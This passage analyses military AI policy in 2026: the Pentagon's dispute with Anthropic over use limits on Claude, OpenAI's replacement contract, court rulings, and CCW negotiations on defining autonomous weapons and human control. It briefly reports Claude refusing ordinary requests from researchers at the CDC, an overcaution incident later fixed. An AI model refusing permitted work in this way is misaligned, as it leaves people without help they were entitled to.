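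Replacing Claude took months. The military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials expected in September to finish moving classified work to other companies by October. When asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, Michael said it did not use it for "war activities".

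Those months are little guide to how long an army could manage if a supplier cut it off, because Anthropic never withdrew its product. It withheld permission for two uses and offered to keep Claude available during a handover. It could not have done much more, because once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed the model, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The limits existed only in the contract. The supplier of an installed model therefore has less power than the people who charge a drone's battery, since the model keeps working without further deliveries.

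There is also no evidence that the refusal kept Claude out of an actual weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any comparable model in autonomous weapons.

### Whether the replacement kept the limit

OpenAI says it has the same limit on autonomous weapons and enforces it better. It supplies its models only through the cloud, so they run in data centres and not on the weapon. In its view, a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. OpenAI also runs its own safety software around the models and can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

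According to Transformer, Anthropic disputes this because drones can connect to data centres through networks of other drones. A model in the cloud could then do most of the work leading up to an attack, while a simpler program on the drone makes the final choice. The objection is convincing for weapons that stay connected but weaker for a drone in heavy jamming, although even there the cloud model could have helped plan the mission before launch.

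OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon is looser than the company's stated limit. The contract allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". But the Pentagon's directive uses a looser standard, human judgment, and does not require a person to control the weapon or stay in the loop, so the clause, read literally, might forbid very little. OpenAI replies that the contract ties the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when they signed it. That protects against later changes but does not make the existing policy stricter. In principles published in July, the company again stated a flat ban on using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*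 (2026).

Anthropic's refusal may have influenced what other suppliers asked for. One of the May agreements calls for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, according to a person who described it to Newsmax. Michael said that guardrails were negotiable. But the Pentagon also wanted AI models that rarely withhold help from users. It had asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to records that *The Intercept* obtained through a lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*).

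The courts have disagreed over how far the government may go against a supplier that refuses. In August, Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, though she accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own vendors. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under another law. The Pentagon had warned that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority found that fear reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. Lin had discussed such an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, noting that it involved the commercial version of Claude, not the national security version,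 and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix it.

ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but held that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

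If the ruling stands, the Pentagon can treat a supplier's limits on use as a security risk even when the supplier means no harm, which makes refusal expensive. Anthropic told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The company survived and went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, describe a surge in public use of Claude alongside greater caution among contractors. A small firm that sells only to the military would have no other sales to offset the lost contracts.

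The government has also tried to limit what suppliers can withhold. President Trump's June memorandum bans disabling military AI systems, which could conflict with OpenAI's control over the safety software around its models. Separately, AI agents need access to computing power for as long as they operate.

### What supply still limits

Defenders of the supply argument can give up the claim about single attacks and still make an important point. An army cannot launch more drones than it can build, move and arm. Its slowest step sets the limit, so automating any other step changes nothing. In this hypothetical unit, the slowest step is fitting warheads:

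| Step | Drones per day at first | With automatic launch | With automatic launch and arming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacture | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Transport | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Arming | 60 | 60 | 500 |
| Launch | 70 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Most attacks per day | 60 | 60 | 80 |

Automating launch makes that step more than fourteen times faster but adds no attacks. Automating arming as well adds only 20 attacks, because the trucks then become the limit. As long as people must do one essential step, the number of attacks over weeks depends on how many people do it and how fast they work. Stockpiled armed drones ease this limit for a while. If the unit saves 3,000 before a war, automatic launchers could release them all in three days.

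Limited supplies reduce harm to civilians by limiting the number of attacks, even though they don't make each attack more accurate. At the same error rate, 60 attacks a day would hit fewer civilian vehicles than 1,000. A government that learns a classifier is faulty can also limit how long the attacks continue by stopping the next supply trucks.

But the government has that power mainly because it commands the people who supply the weapons. The supply argument is much weaker if "people keep control" means that drivers or engineers could stop a campaign their government wants. Automation weakens it further, because a commander who needs five technicians instead of fifty can more easily find five who won't object. Control over supply also doesn't make a government careful. Breedlove told The Cipher Brief that he expects America's opponents to build cheaper weapons with little concern for civilian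 harm, and their supply lines would work just as well for that policy.

A commander who wants to limit harm could control the supply of drones by releasing them in small batches and checking the results of each before sending the next. In the truck example, batches of 10 instead of 40 would reduce the expected number of civilian vehicles hit before the first check from about 20 to about 5. Smaller batches would slow the attack and give the enemy time to react, and the checks would require drones or people that can observe the results.

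## How the CCW describes a weapon that acts without intervention

A commander can choose to release drones in small batches, but an international rule could require such limits only for the weapons it covers. Governments must therefore first agree on which weapons count as "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS), the CCW's name for autonomous weapons. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on a description from 2024 to 2026. The group had still not settled the wording on 3 September 2026, the day before it adopted its final report.

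### What depends on the definition

The set of elements in that report begins with a description of LAWS in paragraph 25, and the prohibitions and duties that follow apply only to weapons that fit it. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross therefore called the paragraph the foundation for all later provisions and urged governments not to narrow it. Weapons outside the description would be exempt from any additional rules the CCW might adopt for LAWS, but they must still comply with international humanitarian law, as Denmark's delegate pointed out during the talks.

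How broadly governments define LAWS also affects how strict a rule they will accept. They can easily ban a class of weapons that nobody owns, but they will agree only to milder rules if the class includes the guns on their own warships. In *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (October 2025), Liu listed the definition among the main disagreements and thought the GGE might not reach consensus. The GGE later agreed on a broad description, but the text containing it isn't a treaty and does not ban LAWS as such.

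### China's and France's narrow definitions

In March 2019 the GGE's chair asked governments whether autonomy is an attribute of a whole weapon system or of its separate tasks, according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019). Definitions based on the whole system tend to be narrow, because almost every weapon involves some human action.

A 2018 Chinese position paper had proposed a very narrow definition of LAWS, with five characteristics. Such weapons are lethal, operate without human intervention or control during their whole task, cannot be stopped once started, attack regardless of conditions and targets, and learn from their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. A ship's gun falls outside this definition because its crew can switch it off. A contact mine comes close to meeting it, but cannot learn. The mine acts with nobody present, explodes whether a ferry or a destroyer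 hits it, and usually has no off switch anyone can reach.

France divided autonomous weapons into two classes. Fully autonomous weapons would act outside any human chain of command, for example by setting their own objectives or changing their mission without human approval. Partially autonomous weapons could find and attack targets by themselves, within a mission that commanders had set. France wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons and regulate partially autonomous ones.

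A definition based on function asks only whether the weapon carries out certain steps of an attack by itself. The results differ greatly for the weapons described earlier:

| Weapon | China's 2018 criteria | France's fully autonomous class | Definition based on function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contact sea mine | Out, it cannot learn | Out, it cannot change its mission | Depends on the wording |
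| Phalanx gun in automatic mode | Out, the crew can stop it | Out, it serves under a ship's captain | In |
| Harpy searching for radars | Out, it attacks only radars | Out, people set the area and frequencies | In |
| Molniya at Zaporizhzhia | Out, nothing suggests that it learns in flight | Out, people chose the petrol station | In, if the software chose the target |
| Bumblebee on a target its pilot marked | Out | Out | Out |

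None of these weapons meets either narrow definition, and there is no public evidence of any weapon that does. A ban limited to such weapons would not have required armies to give up any known weapon. It might still have been useful as a precaution, like the ban on blinding lasers that CCW governments adopted in 1995, before any army had used them in war. France's proposal went further than China's criteria because its rules for partially autonomous weapons would have covered Phalanx and Harpy.

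### The rolling text of December 2025

The GGE worked from a "rolling text" that its chair revised as the talks went on. The version dated 18 December, *Rolling text* (2025), uses the function-based approach. All of its wording was provisional, because the group had agreed that no part had consensus until the whole text did.

It describes a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". A single system can therefore consist of several machines. If a radar on a truck identifies an aircraft and a missile battery five kilometres away fires at it without human intervention, the radar and the battery together could count as a LAWS even though neither could complete the attack alone. Israel's delegate later objected that "functionally integrated" was ambiguous and potentially too broad. Several delegations preferred to say that the components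 "operate together".

The combination must be able to "identify, select, and engage a target". The text joins the three verbs with "and", so a weapon that performs only two of these functions does not qualify. The previous version had only "select and engage", as the US directive does. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, described the choice of functions as one of the most debated issues of the September 2025 session. The chair then restored "identify", according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

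Adding "identify" makes the description narrower. Suppose a soldier identifies five trucks as enemy vehicles and a drone selects which of them to hit. The drone selects and engages a target but has not identified one, so it fits the older wording better than the newer. A contact mine could also fall outside the newer wording, because it reacts to touch without identifying what touched it.

The weapon must also do all this "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks". The last six words limit the requirement to identifying, selecting and engaging, whereas China's 2018 criteria concerned the whole task. Someone who plans the mission and launches the weapon has not intervened in those three steps. On a natural reading, a supervisor who could stop an attack but lets it go ahead has not intervened either, so the description covers weapons with a person on the loop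 as well as those with a person out of it. It does not cover weapons that need a person to approve each attack, because giving approval is an intervention.

The chair had also replaced "user" with "operator", which may be narrower. The US directive defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system (Sari 2026, *Target Selection by AWS*). That definition could exclude a commander at headquarters. By August 2026 the draft referred to "a human", and several delegations accepted an American suggestion to write "a human being".

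Three points follow the description. Under point A, a weapon still counts as a LAWS even if a human operator sets its target parameters. Without this point, the description would cover almost nothing, because someone always has to tell the weapon what to look for. General Breedlove's argument that no weapon is truly autonomous therefore does not apply under the rolling text. Point B deals with uses that kill nobody. Point C lets governments change the description later, possibly to exclude certain types of system.

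### A specific group of targets

By August 2026 point A had become paragraph 25(a), with a new second sentence that excludes a system when "the personnel planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack" determine the specific target or group of targets. In the debate of 31 August, Spain's delegate called the paragraph a compromise between two opposing positions, with a first sentence that includes weapons and a second that makes an exception. The UN's transcript of the debate, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), was made with speech-recognition software, which can get individual words wrong.

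The exception excludes fire-and-forget missiles, but how much else it excludes depends on what counts as a "group". If "enemy tanks in this district" is a group, a drone that searches the whole district for tanks is not a LAWS, and the exception in the second sentence cancels the first.

Bangladesh wanted the text to refer to a "group of specific targets", to make clear that a person had determined each target. It feared that the wording "specific group of targets" could let the machine pick individual targets from a broader category. Panama and Colombia also supported the change, which the Red Cross had suggested. South Korea's delegate thought a second "specific" there would be redundant.

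Norway's delegate offered the most detailed reading the next day, according to the UN transcript of 1 September. Norway understood the exception to cover one individual target, such as a vehicle with a known licence plate, or one group whose members are together in space and time, such as a convoy of tanks on a particular road. On this reading, nobody has to single out each tank in the convoy, but the exception does not apply if an operator names three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield.

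Oddly, under the last part of this reading, a weapon sent after three people whom the operator picked individually would count as a LAWS, but one sent after a convoy would not, even though picking the three people is the more precise choice. Norway's concern makes more sense if the aim is to limit how far the weapon roams, since a convoy, unlike scattered targets, keeps it in one place.

On 4 September, a few hours before the group adopted the report, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded how the group understood the phrase. According to a UN transcript of the meeting, he said that a specific group is one that the people behind the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. By contrast, setting a category or class within which the system itself decides which objects to attack is like setting target parameters, so it does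 not take a weapon out of scope.

This interpretation largely meets Bangladesh's concern, although the chair kept the wording that Bangladesh had criticised. It also gives a practical test, which is whether the weapon could attack an object nobody knew about at launch. A munition that searches a district for tanks can, but one sent against a convoy should not be able to.

When the chair invited comments on the understandings, no delegation disputed them. Türkiye said it would not discuss paragraph 25, but noted in a wider statement that the characterization is descriptive and leaves future understandings open. Still, the chair gave this explanation in a statement, not in the paragraph, so a government could later argue for a looser reading of "group".

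### How long a choice of target lasts

The exception has another weakness, which Ireland called a loophole. A person may have chosen a specific target, but the longer the weapon operates and the farther it travels, the less reliable that person's assessment becomes. In 20 seconds, a tank moving at 40 km/h can get about 220 metres from where the operator saw it. In 20 minutes it can get more than 13 km away, and the operator cannot know who will be near it by then.

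Brazil proposed that the exception should apply only if people had also determined the conditions of the attack. The chair tried the wording "and the moment of engagement". Israel opposed this, arguing that the essential question is who determines the target, and that a person who has done so has already made the critical judgment. China objected that since the First World War some weapons have gone off only when something triggers them, so their operators cannot know the moment in advance. The chair's wording would have classified many weapons that China does not consider autonomous as LAWS.

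Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement", and the United States "timing of attack". Singapore's delegate answered that nobody can determine the circumstances of an attack, because weather and enemy action are beyond an operator's control. He suggested instead that personnel should "take into account the anticipated circumstances".

The Israeli position is persuasive for an attack that lasts seconds but much weaker for the waiting drones in Ukraine. An operator might load a picture of a general's car into such a drone and leave it beside a road for nine days. A person has determined the specific target, but on the ninth day the general's children may be in the car. Brazil's condition would probably make that drone a LAWS, because nobody could determine the circumstances of an attack so far ahead. The understandings the chair recorded on 4 September cover who determines the targets but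 not how long that decision remains valid.

### Capability and design purpose

Some delegations wanted the description to cover only weapons designed to attack without intervention, or only those whose primary function was to do so. According to the chair, the group considered these proposals but did not adopt them. The description uses the words "is capable of", so it depends on what a system can do.

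The difference matters because the manufacturer decides how to describe a weapon's purpose. Israel Aerospace Industries claims that a person takes part in every Harpy attack, and under a test of purpose it could use that claim to argue that Harpy is not a LAWS. The claim would matter less under a test of capability, which depends on what the munition does after launch.

The same issue lay behind a dispute over the words "can" and "to". The December text referred to components that "can" identify, select and engage a target, while a draft from the September session referred to components that operate together "to" do so. Israel preferred "to" because it thought the word linked the components more clearly to the functions. Britain, Germany, Norway, Canada and Japan wanted to restore "can". "To" could have suggested a purpose, so "is capable of" is closer to what those five states wanted.

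A test of capability is harder to apply from outside, though. The computer found in the Zaporizhzhia drone can run software that follows a marked target or software that searches for its own targets. Many drones are capable of autonomous attack if hardware alone counts. If only the installed software counts, an army could add the capability with an update the night before a mission. The chair did not say which he meant. Counting only installed software seems more sensible, because a hardware test would include drones that nobody has programmed to select targets.

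### The dispute over "lethal"

The GGE's mandate has always referred to "lethal" weapons, although humanitarian law has no such criterion. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, a consensus was emerging by 2021 that lethality is not an intrinsic feature of autonomous weapons. The December text kept the word in the name, but under point B a system can still be a LAWS if someone uses it without killing anyone, for example to destroy equipment or cause injury.

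In the final week, South Korea suggested adding "with lethal force" to the opening sentence. Greece called lethality crucial, and Israel welcomed the words because they reflected the focus on lethal systems. Belgium feared that they would exclude less-than-lethal weapons and cyber weapons. Whether those weapons are excluded also depends on other rules. Panama argued that the law protects civilians from injury as well as death, and protects their property. Switzerland proposed "with force" as a compromise.

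Much of this disagreement came from two meanings of "lethal", which can describe what a weapon is able to do or what happens in a particular attack. A loitering munition that destroys an unattended radar has killed nobody, but its warhead could have. New Zealand's delegate said that if the word went into the opening sentence, it would have to refer to capability.

The chair's understandings follow the same approach. He said that "is capable of" also applies to "the manner of engagement", and that the opening sentence and point B form a single package. A weapon that can kill therefore counts even when an army uses it only against equipment, which leaves most missiles, guns and armed drones in scope. If the description requires the ability to use lethal force, it probably excludes a device that can only jam a radio or stop an engine. Switzerland's wording, "with force", would be more likely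 to cover such a device.

### Four weapons under paragraph 25

A drone homing on a tank that its pilot has marked falls under the exception, even if it loses its radio link in the last seconds, because a person carrying out the attack determined the specific target. A government would have more trouble claiming the exception if the tank drives behind a wall and the drone's software searches for it again. The software may lock on to a similar tank nearby, in which case the software selected that target and the pilot determined only the one the drone lost.

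Under the CCW description, a munition that searches for any radar is a LAWS. Its planners may have set the frequencies, search area and hours, but within these parameters the machine still chooses from a class, "any radar of this type". Radars that might appear in a valley are not a specific group, because nobody has identified them. If the planners identify three particular radars at an airfield and restrict the munition to those, they have determined a specific group, so the munition falls outside the description even if it decides which of the three to hit. For CCW purposes, this clarifies what counts as a specific group, which the US directive leaves vague when it allows semi-autonomous weapons to attack "specific target groups".

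The Zaporizhzhia petrol station is harder to place than either of these. If the operators sent the Molniya there and the software chose a propane tank, Russia could argue that the operators had determined a specific group of objects in one place, much like Norway's convoy. An opponent would reply that they had named a location and a class of object, and left the machine to choose within that class. The reply is stronger if nobody had established which tanks were there that day. But because Russia could make this argument, the CCW text might not cover the best-documented case of a drone choosing its own target.

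If the chair's reading holds, a ship's gun in automatic mode is a LAWS because it identifies, selects and fires on incoming objects without anyone intervening. Its defensive purpose is irrelevant. It usually shoots at missiles, but it still qualifies because it could also kill the crew of an aircraft. A sailor's ability to stop the gun doesn't change its classification unless the sailor takes part in choosing the target. When the crew approves every shot, they determine each target themselves, so the exception should apply to those attacks even though the gun has not changed.

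Dozens of navies would therefore own LAWS, many of which they bought decades ago. Some may ask for an exemption for defensive guns during the two years that governments have given the GGE to develop an instrument (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Point C of the December text would have allowed such an exemption. An exemption would be easier to defend if it depended on the gun's surroundings rather than on the word "defensive", because a gun that protects a ship in the open ocean can also fire across a busy shipping lane.

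## What control the CCW text asks for

The CCW text bans the use of LAWS if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects, and it lists measures that help people do so. It does not ban attacks with nobody in the loop as such, so a weapon that fits the description in paragraph 25 may still carry them out. Most of the listed measures can be in place before launch. In the GGE's last week, governments argued over whether human judgment may also end before launch.

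### The ban on unpredictable effects

The December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS bans using LAWS "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". The ban depends on the circumstances of use, so it can apply to a design in one place but not in another.

To anticipate a weapon's effects, people need to know how often it makes mistakes in conditions like those where they will use it. This knowledge alone does not protect anyone. In the earlier example of drones hunting tanks, planners who know that about half of the flagged vehicles will be civilian can anticipate the effects quite well, but they still have to limit those effects.

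The ban adds most where planners lack good figures, for example when an army has tested a classifier only in summer but wants to use it in snow. The ICRC considers the ban essential and reads it together with a paragraph in the July 2026 draft that requires LAWS to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

The other prohibitions mostly repeat existing law. They cover LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, and attacks on civilians or civilian objects. The prohibition on attacking civilian objects would cover the Russian attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia if the station was civilian, as it appeared to be, whether a person or the software chose the propane tank.

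### Limits on targets, time and area

The December text then lists measures through which governments "should" ensure human judgment and control. A responsible chain of command should operate the weapon, and a person in it should assess the legal obligations. Those responsible should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including by learning in the field. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should have a mechanism that destroys or disables it.

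The radar hunter could meet all of these requirements without a radio link. Its library would contain only military radars, its search area would exclude the airport, and a timer would destroy it after perhaps twenty minutes. The timer is enough because the December text joins deactivation and self-destruction with "and/or". The quadcopters that a Ukrainian drone maker says attacked everything they encountered near Bakhmut would not have met the limit on target types.

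None of the measures sets a numerical limit. According to a UN transcript, the ICRC's delegate cited this on 1 September 2026 as a reason to keep them mandatory, since armies could still choose the area and the hours. An army could also abuse that freedom by leaving a weapon beside a road for nine days and calling this a limited duration. By contrast, the CCW's own rules on scattered mines set deadlines of 30 and 120 days.

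The limit on changing the mission would stop a munition that finds no radars from attacking trucks instead. Under the September draft, a person had to carry out or authorise any substantial change. Belgium's delegate worried that this person might be an employee of the manufacturer, and wanted the text to specify someone operating the system. Israel's delegate objected to requiring a person at all, because software can make lawful updates within limits that engineers have set in advance. He proposed forbidding only changes that would violate IHL. That would work in situations the engineers had foreseen, but in other situations nobody would be checking the changes.

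The American delegate wanted armies to deactivate a LAWS "to the extent feasible" once it no longer serves its military purpose, wording he took from Amended Protocol II. A drone waiting in ambush serves its purpose for as long as the enemy might use the road, so this could allow a very long wait. China suggested that designers include deactivation and self-destruction "as needed", and mentioned small weapons that shut down automatically when they lose their connection.

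Governments also disagreed on whether an army has to take all of these measures. The ICRC regarded them as a minimum for every autonomous weapon, while Israel, Canada and Australia saw them as options that depend on the circumstances. Bangladesh feared that phrases such as "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional. Norway praised the chair's opening sentence for calling the measures neither mandatory nor optional. This wording helped the group towards consensus, but it also lets two governments accept the same list and draw opposite conclusions about what it requires.

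### What the drafts lost

| Subject | December 2025 text | Chair's draft of 1 September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Target types, duration and area | Included | Included |
| Number of attacks the weapon can make by itself | Included | Deleted |
| Restriction to military objects | Included | Already gone from the July draft |
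| Changes to the mission | None that are significant without human intervention | None that are substantial unless a person makes or authorises them |
| Ending the danger | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or both | Timely deactivation or neutralisation |

The ICRC particularly regretted the loss of the restriction on targets. It wanted to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. It cited the December text as a precedent, although the wording there was only "military objects".

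The words "by nature" matter because many things are lawful targets only temporarily. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to ordinary service. A camera can recognise a bus but usually cannot tell whether its passengers are soldiers, whereas a battle tank is a military object whoever is inside. The restriction would therefore have ruled out software that looks for propane tanks in petrol stations, even if an army claimed that its enemy was refuelling there.

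The restriction would also have constrained armies by requiring a person to select targets that are lawful because of how they are used, such as trucks full of ammunition and warehouses used as barracks. It would not have prevented a classifier from mistaking a tractor for a tank.

The deleted limit on the number of attacks addressed another problem. If each attack has a probability *p* of hitting a civilian object, and the errors are independent, the probability that *n* attacks hit at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an error rate of 10%:

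| Attacks before a person has to authorise more | Chance of hitting at least one civilian object |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

Limits on time and area do not replace a limit on the number of engagements, because twenty drones can attack in a single valley within an hour. Norway wanted the deleted limit restored, and its delegate called a limit on engagements before "some kind of reauthorization" a very practical way to keep results in line with what the commander intended. Nigeria and the ICRC also wanted it restored, while Denmark welcomed the deletion. The draft still limited the "scale of operation". Norway accepted that this covers the number of attacks, but a commander who reads only that phrase may not think to count them.

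### How "control and human judgment" came about

Belgium's delegate recalled that many governments originally wanted "meaningful human control" and accepted "human judgment and control" as a compromise. According to Reaching Critical Will, the GGE was still debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant in September 2025. The July 2026 draft used the phrase without "context-appropriate". On 1 September the chair proposed "control and human judgment" and a separate paragraph making the requirement depend on the operational context and the weapon's characteristics.

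Israel supported the new order. Its delegate said that "human judgment and control", as a single concept, suggested ongoing human control, whereas people can also exercise judgment through design, mission planning and the decision to activate. Britain's delegate argued that human mechanisms are only some of the controls an army needs, and that the critical point is to keep human judgment in applying the law.

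Pakistan replied that people take every control measure, so "control" without "human" might suggest that a machine can control itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) likewise wanted "human" tied to both terms. China preferred the old wording too, because it regarded human control as the core of the provision. Sri Lanka's delegate wanted judgment first because guilt for a war crime depends on what a person knew and intended, and she feared that courts would struggle to convict a commander whose role was merely technical.

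The chair answered part of this criticism in the next sentence, which stated that human beings exercise the control, "directly or indirectly". The word order then matters less than what "indirectly" allows. Sri Lanka considered the word a loophole for replacing supervision with programming before the mission. Bangladesh's delegate warned that it should not let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural". His concern fits the experience with humans approving AI-proposed targets.

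The sentence also set a condition for indirect control, which people could exercise "provided they determine", from the attack's anticipated effects, that the attack will comply with IHL. Pakistan's delegate thought a government could make that determination in good faith before launch and treat the requirement as met, regardless of what it could do about the weapon afterwards. He distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. Israel disliked the same condition because it seemed to demand a human decision for each use, which in Israel's view the law does not require.

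### The dispute over continuous control

Ireland proposed that people also keep the ability to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Under this proposal, a commander who learns that a radar crew has moved next to a clinic would need some way to act on that information.

Singapore's delegate objected that constant human control seemed to contradict the notion of autonomy. He also said it was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person can hardly intervene meaningfully.

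He was right about the hardest cases, such as the fast missile in the earlier example. But a munition that circles for nine hours gives a person plenty of time to act if the radio link works. The air defence objection therefore supports an exception for fast attacks more than it supports dropping the requirement for every weapon.

Finland's delegate noted that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can stop the attack. She would have accepted Ireland's proposal without its last words. She also argued that an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence can abort an attack at any time during the operation. That could make the weapon safer than an artillery shell, but it can abort only for reasons its software can detect.

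Norway denied that Ireland's wording meant constant control. The Norwegian delegate said that if the law requires a judgment at some moment, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment. A decision before activation may be enough, but not always, because Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires constant care, and so a new assessment when circumstances change. The Protocol is a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians. Norway proposed adding the case of changed circumstances to the Irish text.

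On Norway's reading, a weapon without a link would be acceptable only where nothing important is likely to change during the mission. This seems the most sensible position in the debate. The condition is easy to meet for a ship's gun that fires for a few seconds in the open sea and much harder for a drone that waits for days beside a road. It would be difficult to apply, though, because planners would have to predict how likely a change is, and armies would probably be optimistic.

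The United States acknowledged Ireland's concern that a long time may pass between a human judgment and its effects, and suggested measures "to the extent feasible" to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack. This wording is weak because feasibility depends partly on design. An army could build a munition without a radio and then justify not cancelling an attack on the grounds that it was infeasible.

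Türkiye rejected continuous control most explicitly. According to another UN transcript, its delegate said on 4 September that "control and human judgment" should not mean constant direct human control at every phase of use. She added that the phrase created no new legal standard, and that software may still navigate and protect the weapon within a mission that a person has authorised. No delegation contradicted her at that meeting.

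At a preparatory meeting in September, Austria's delegate later complained that a few delegations, which he did not name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the final text lacked important paragraphs. His statement is in the United Nations' transcript of the meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026) refers to an earlier report that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing the draft and removed a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. Austria's complaint makes that report more plausible but does not confirm it.

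### Control over effects

The ICRC offered a way around the dispute. Its delegate agreed with Switzerland, Ireland, France and others that IHL doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. In the ICRC's view, the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. The ICRC derives this requirement from existing rules and doesn't regard it as a new standard.

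An artillery crew cannot steer an ordinary shell after firing it, but the crew knows roughly where and when the shell will land, so it can judge beforehand who is likely to be there. With an autonomous weapon, the crew knows neither the exact place nor the exact time. Limits on area and duration reduce that uncertainty, and limits on target types reduce uncertainty about what the weapon will hit. The more a commander restricts all of these, the closer the weapon comes to being as predictable as a shell.

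This idea explains why the text can accept an out-of-the-loop weapon. It also shows that the text should not accept one when a small change on the ground could make a lawful attack unlawful and nobody could respond, because control over effects then fails. The ICRC therefore shared New Zealand's concern that the chair's sentence covered only the human determination, when people also have to put compliance into practice.

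Control over effects is a demanding standard if governments apply it honestly. It doesn't specify how certain a commander must be of those effects, and Singapore insisted on keeping the word "anticipated" because the law does not require perfect prediction. A commander could therefore comply and still kill civilians, as with any other weapon, but a person using a rifle can react to what happens between shots.

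### The proposed ban on weapons that target people

The ICRC wants to ban any LAWS that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profiles represent people. The September text does not contain such a ban. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as any that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

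The ICRC mainly argues that such weapons would create a significant risk of unlawful attacks in almost any realistic combat situation. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes a protected person, and this can happen within a second. Software that recognises the shape of a human body would also need to detect raised hands or an injury and interpret them correctly. It would have to distinguish a fighter from a civilian, who may be carrying a rifle for protection. Fewer of these problems arise with a weapon that attacks tanks.

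Autonomous weapons also raise concerns outside war. Police may use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, so using a machine that attacks people matching a profile would probably break human rights law. The ICRC also expects that some armed groups would acquire or modify the weapons. The UN human rights office, cited by Anews, warned that criminal organisations could find it increasingly easy to get them unless governments prohibit them.

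The ban would not affect most of the older weapons, such as Phalanx, which responds to fast-moving objects, and Harpy, which responds to radar signals, even though both may kill people. It would prohibit border guns that fire at approaching people and drones that recognise soldiers. It would not directly protect people inside vehicles, because a drone that attacks trucks does not have a human target profile. An army could also try to avoid the ban by training software to detect rifles or motorcycles. The ICRC's wording might still cover such software, since a profile can represent a person without showing a body.

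Schmitt and Thurnher objected that bans might rule out weapons that harm fewer civilians. Their objection applies here too, but it is weakest for weapons that have to recognise surrender, and nobody has publicly shown that a weapon can do this.

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that international law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions. He claimed, without giving an example, that LAWS could significantly reduce harm. He accepted that human control is important, but wanted each country to decide what form it takes. Israel likewise considers existing IHL sufficient. Türkiye opposed treating the GGE's work as a step towards a treaty.

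The United States also opposed a binding agreement, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. In the September debate, its delegate tied his proposals to existing rules, which in his view always require a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. On the last of these, he wanted stronger wording than the chair's, because the law requires people to limit the effects, not just to be able to limit them.

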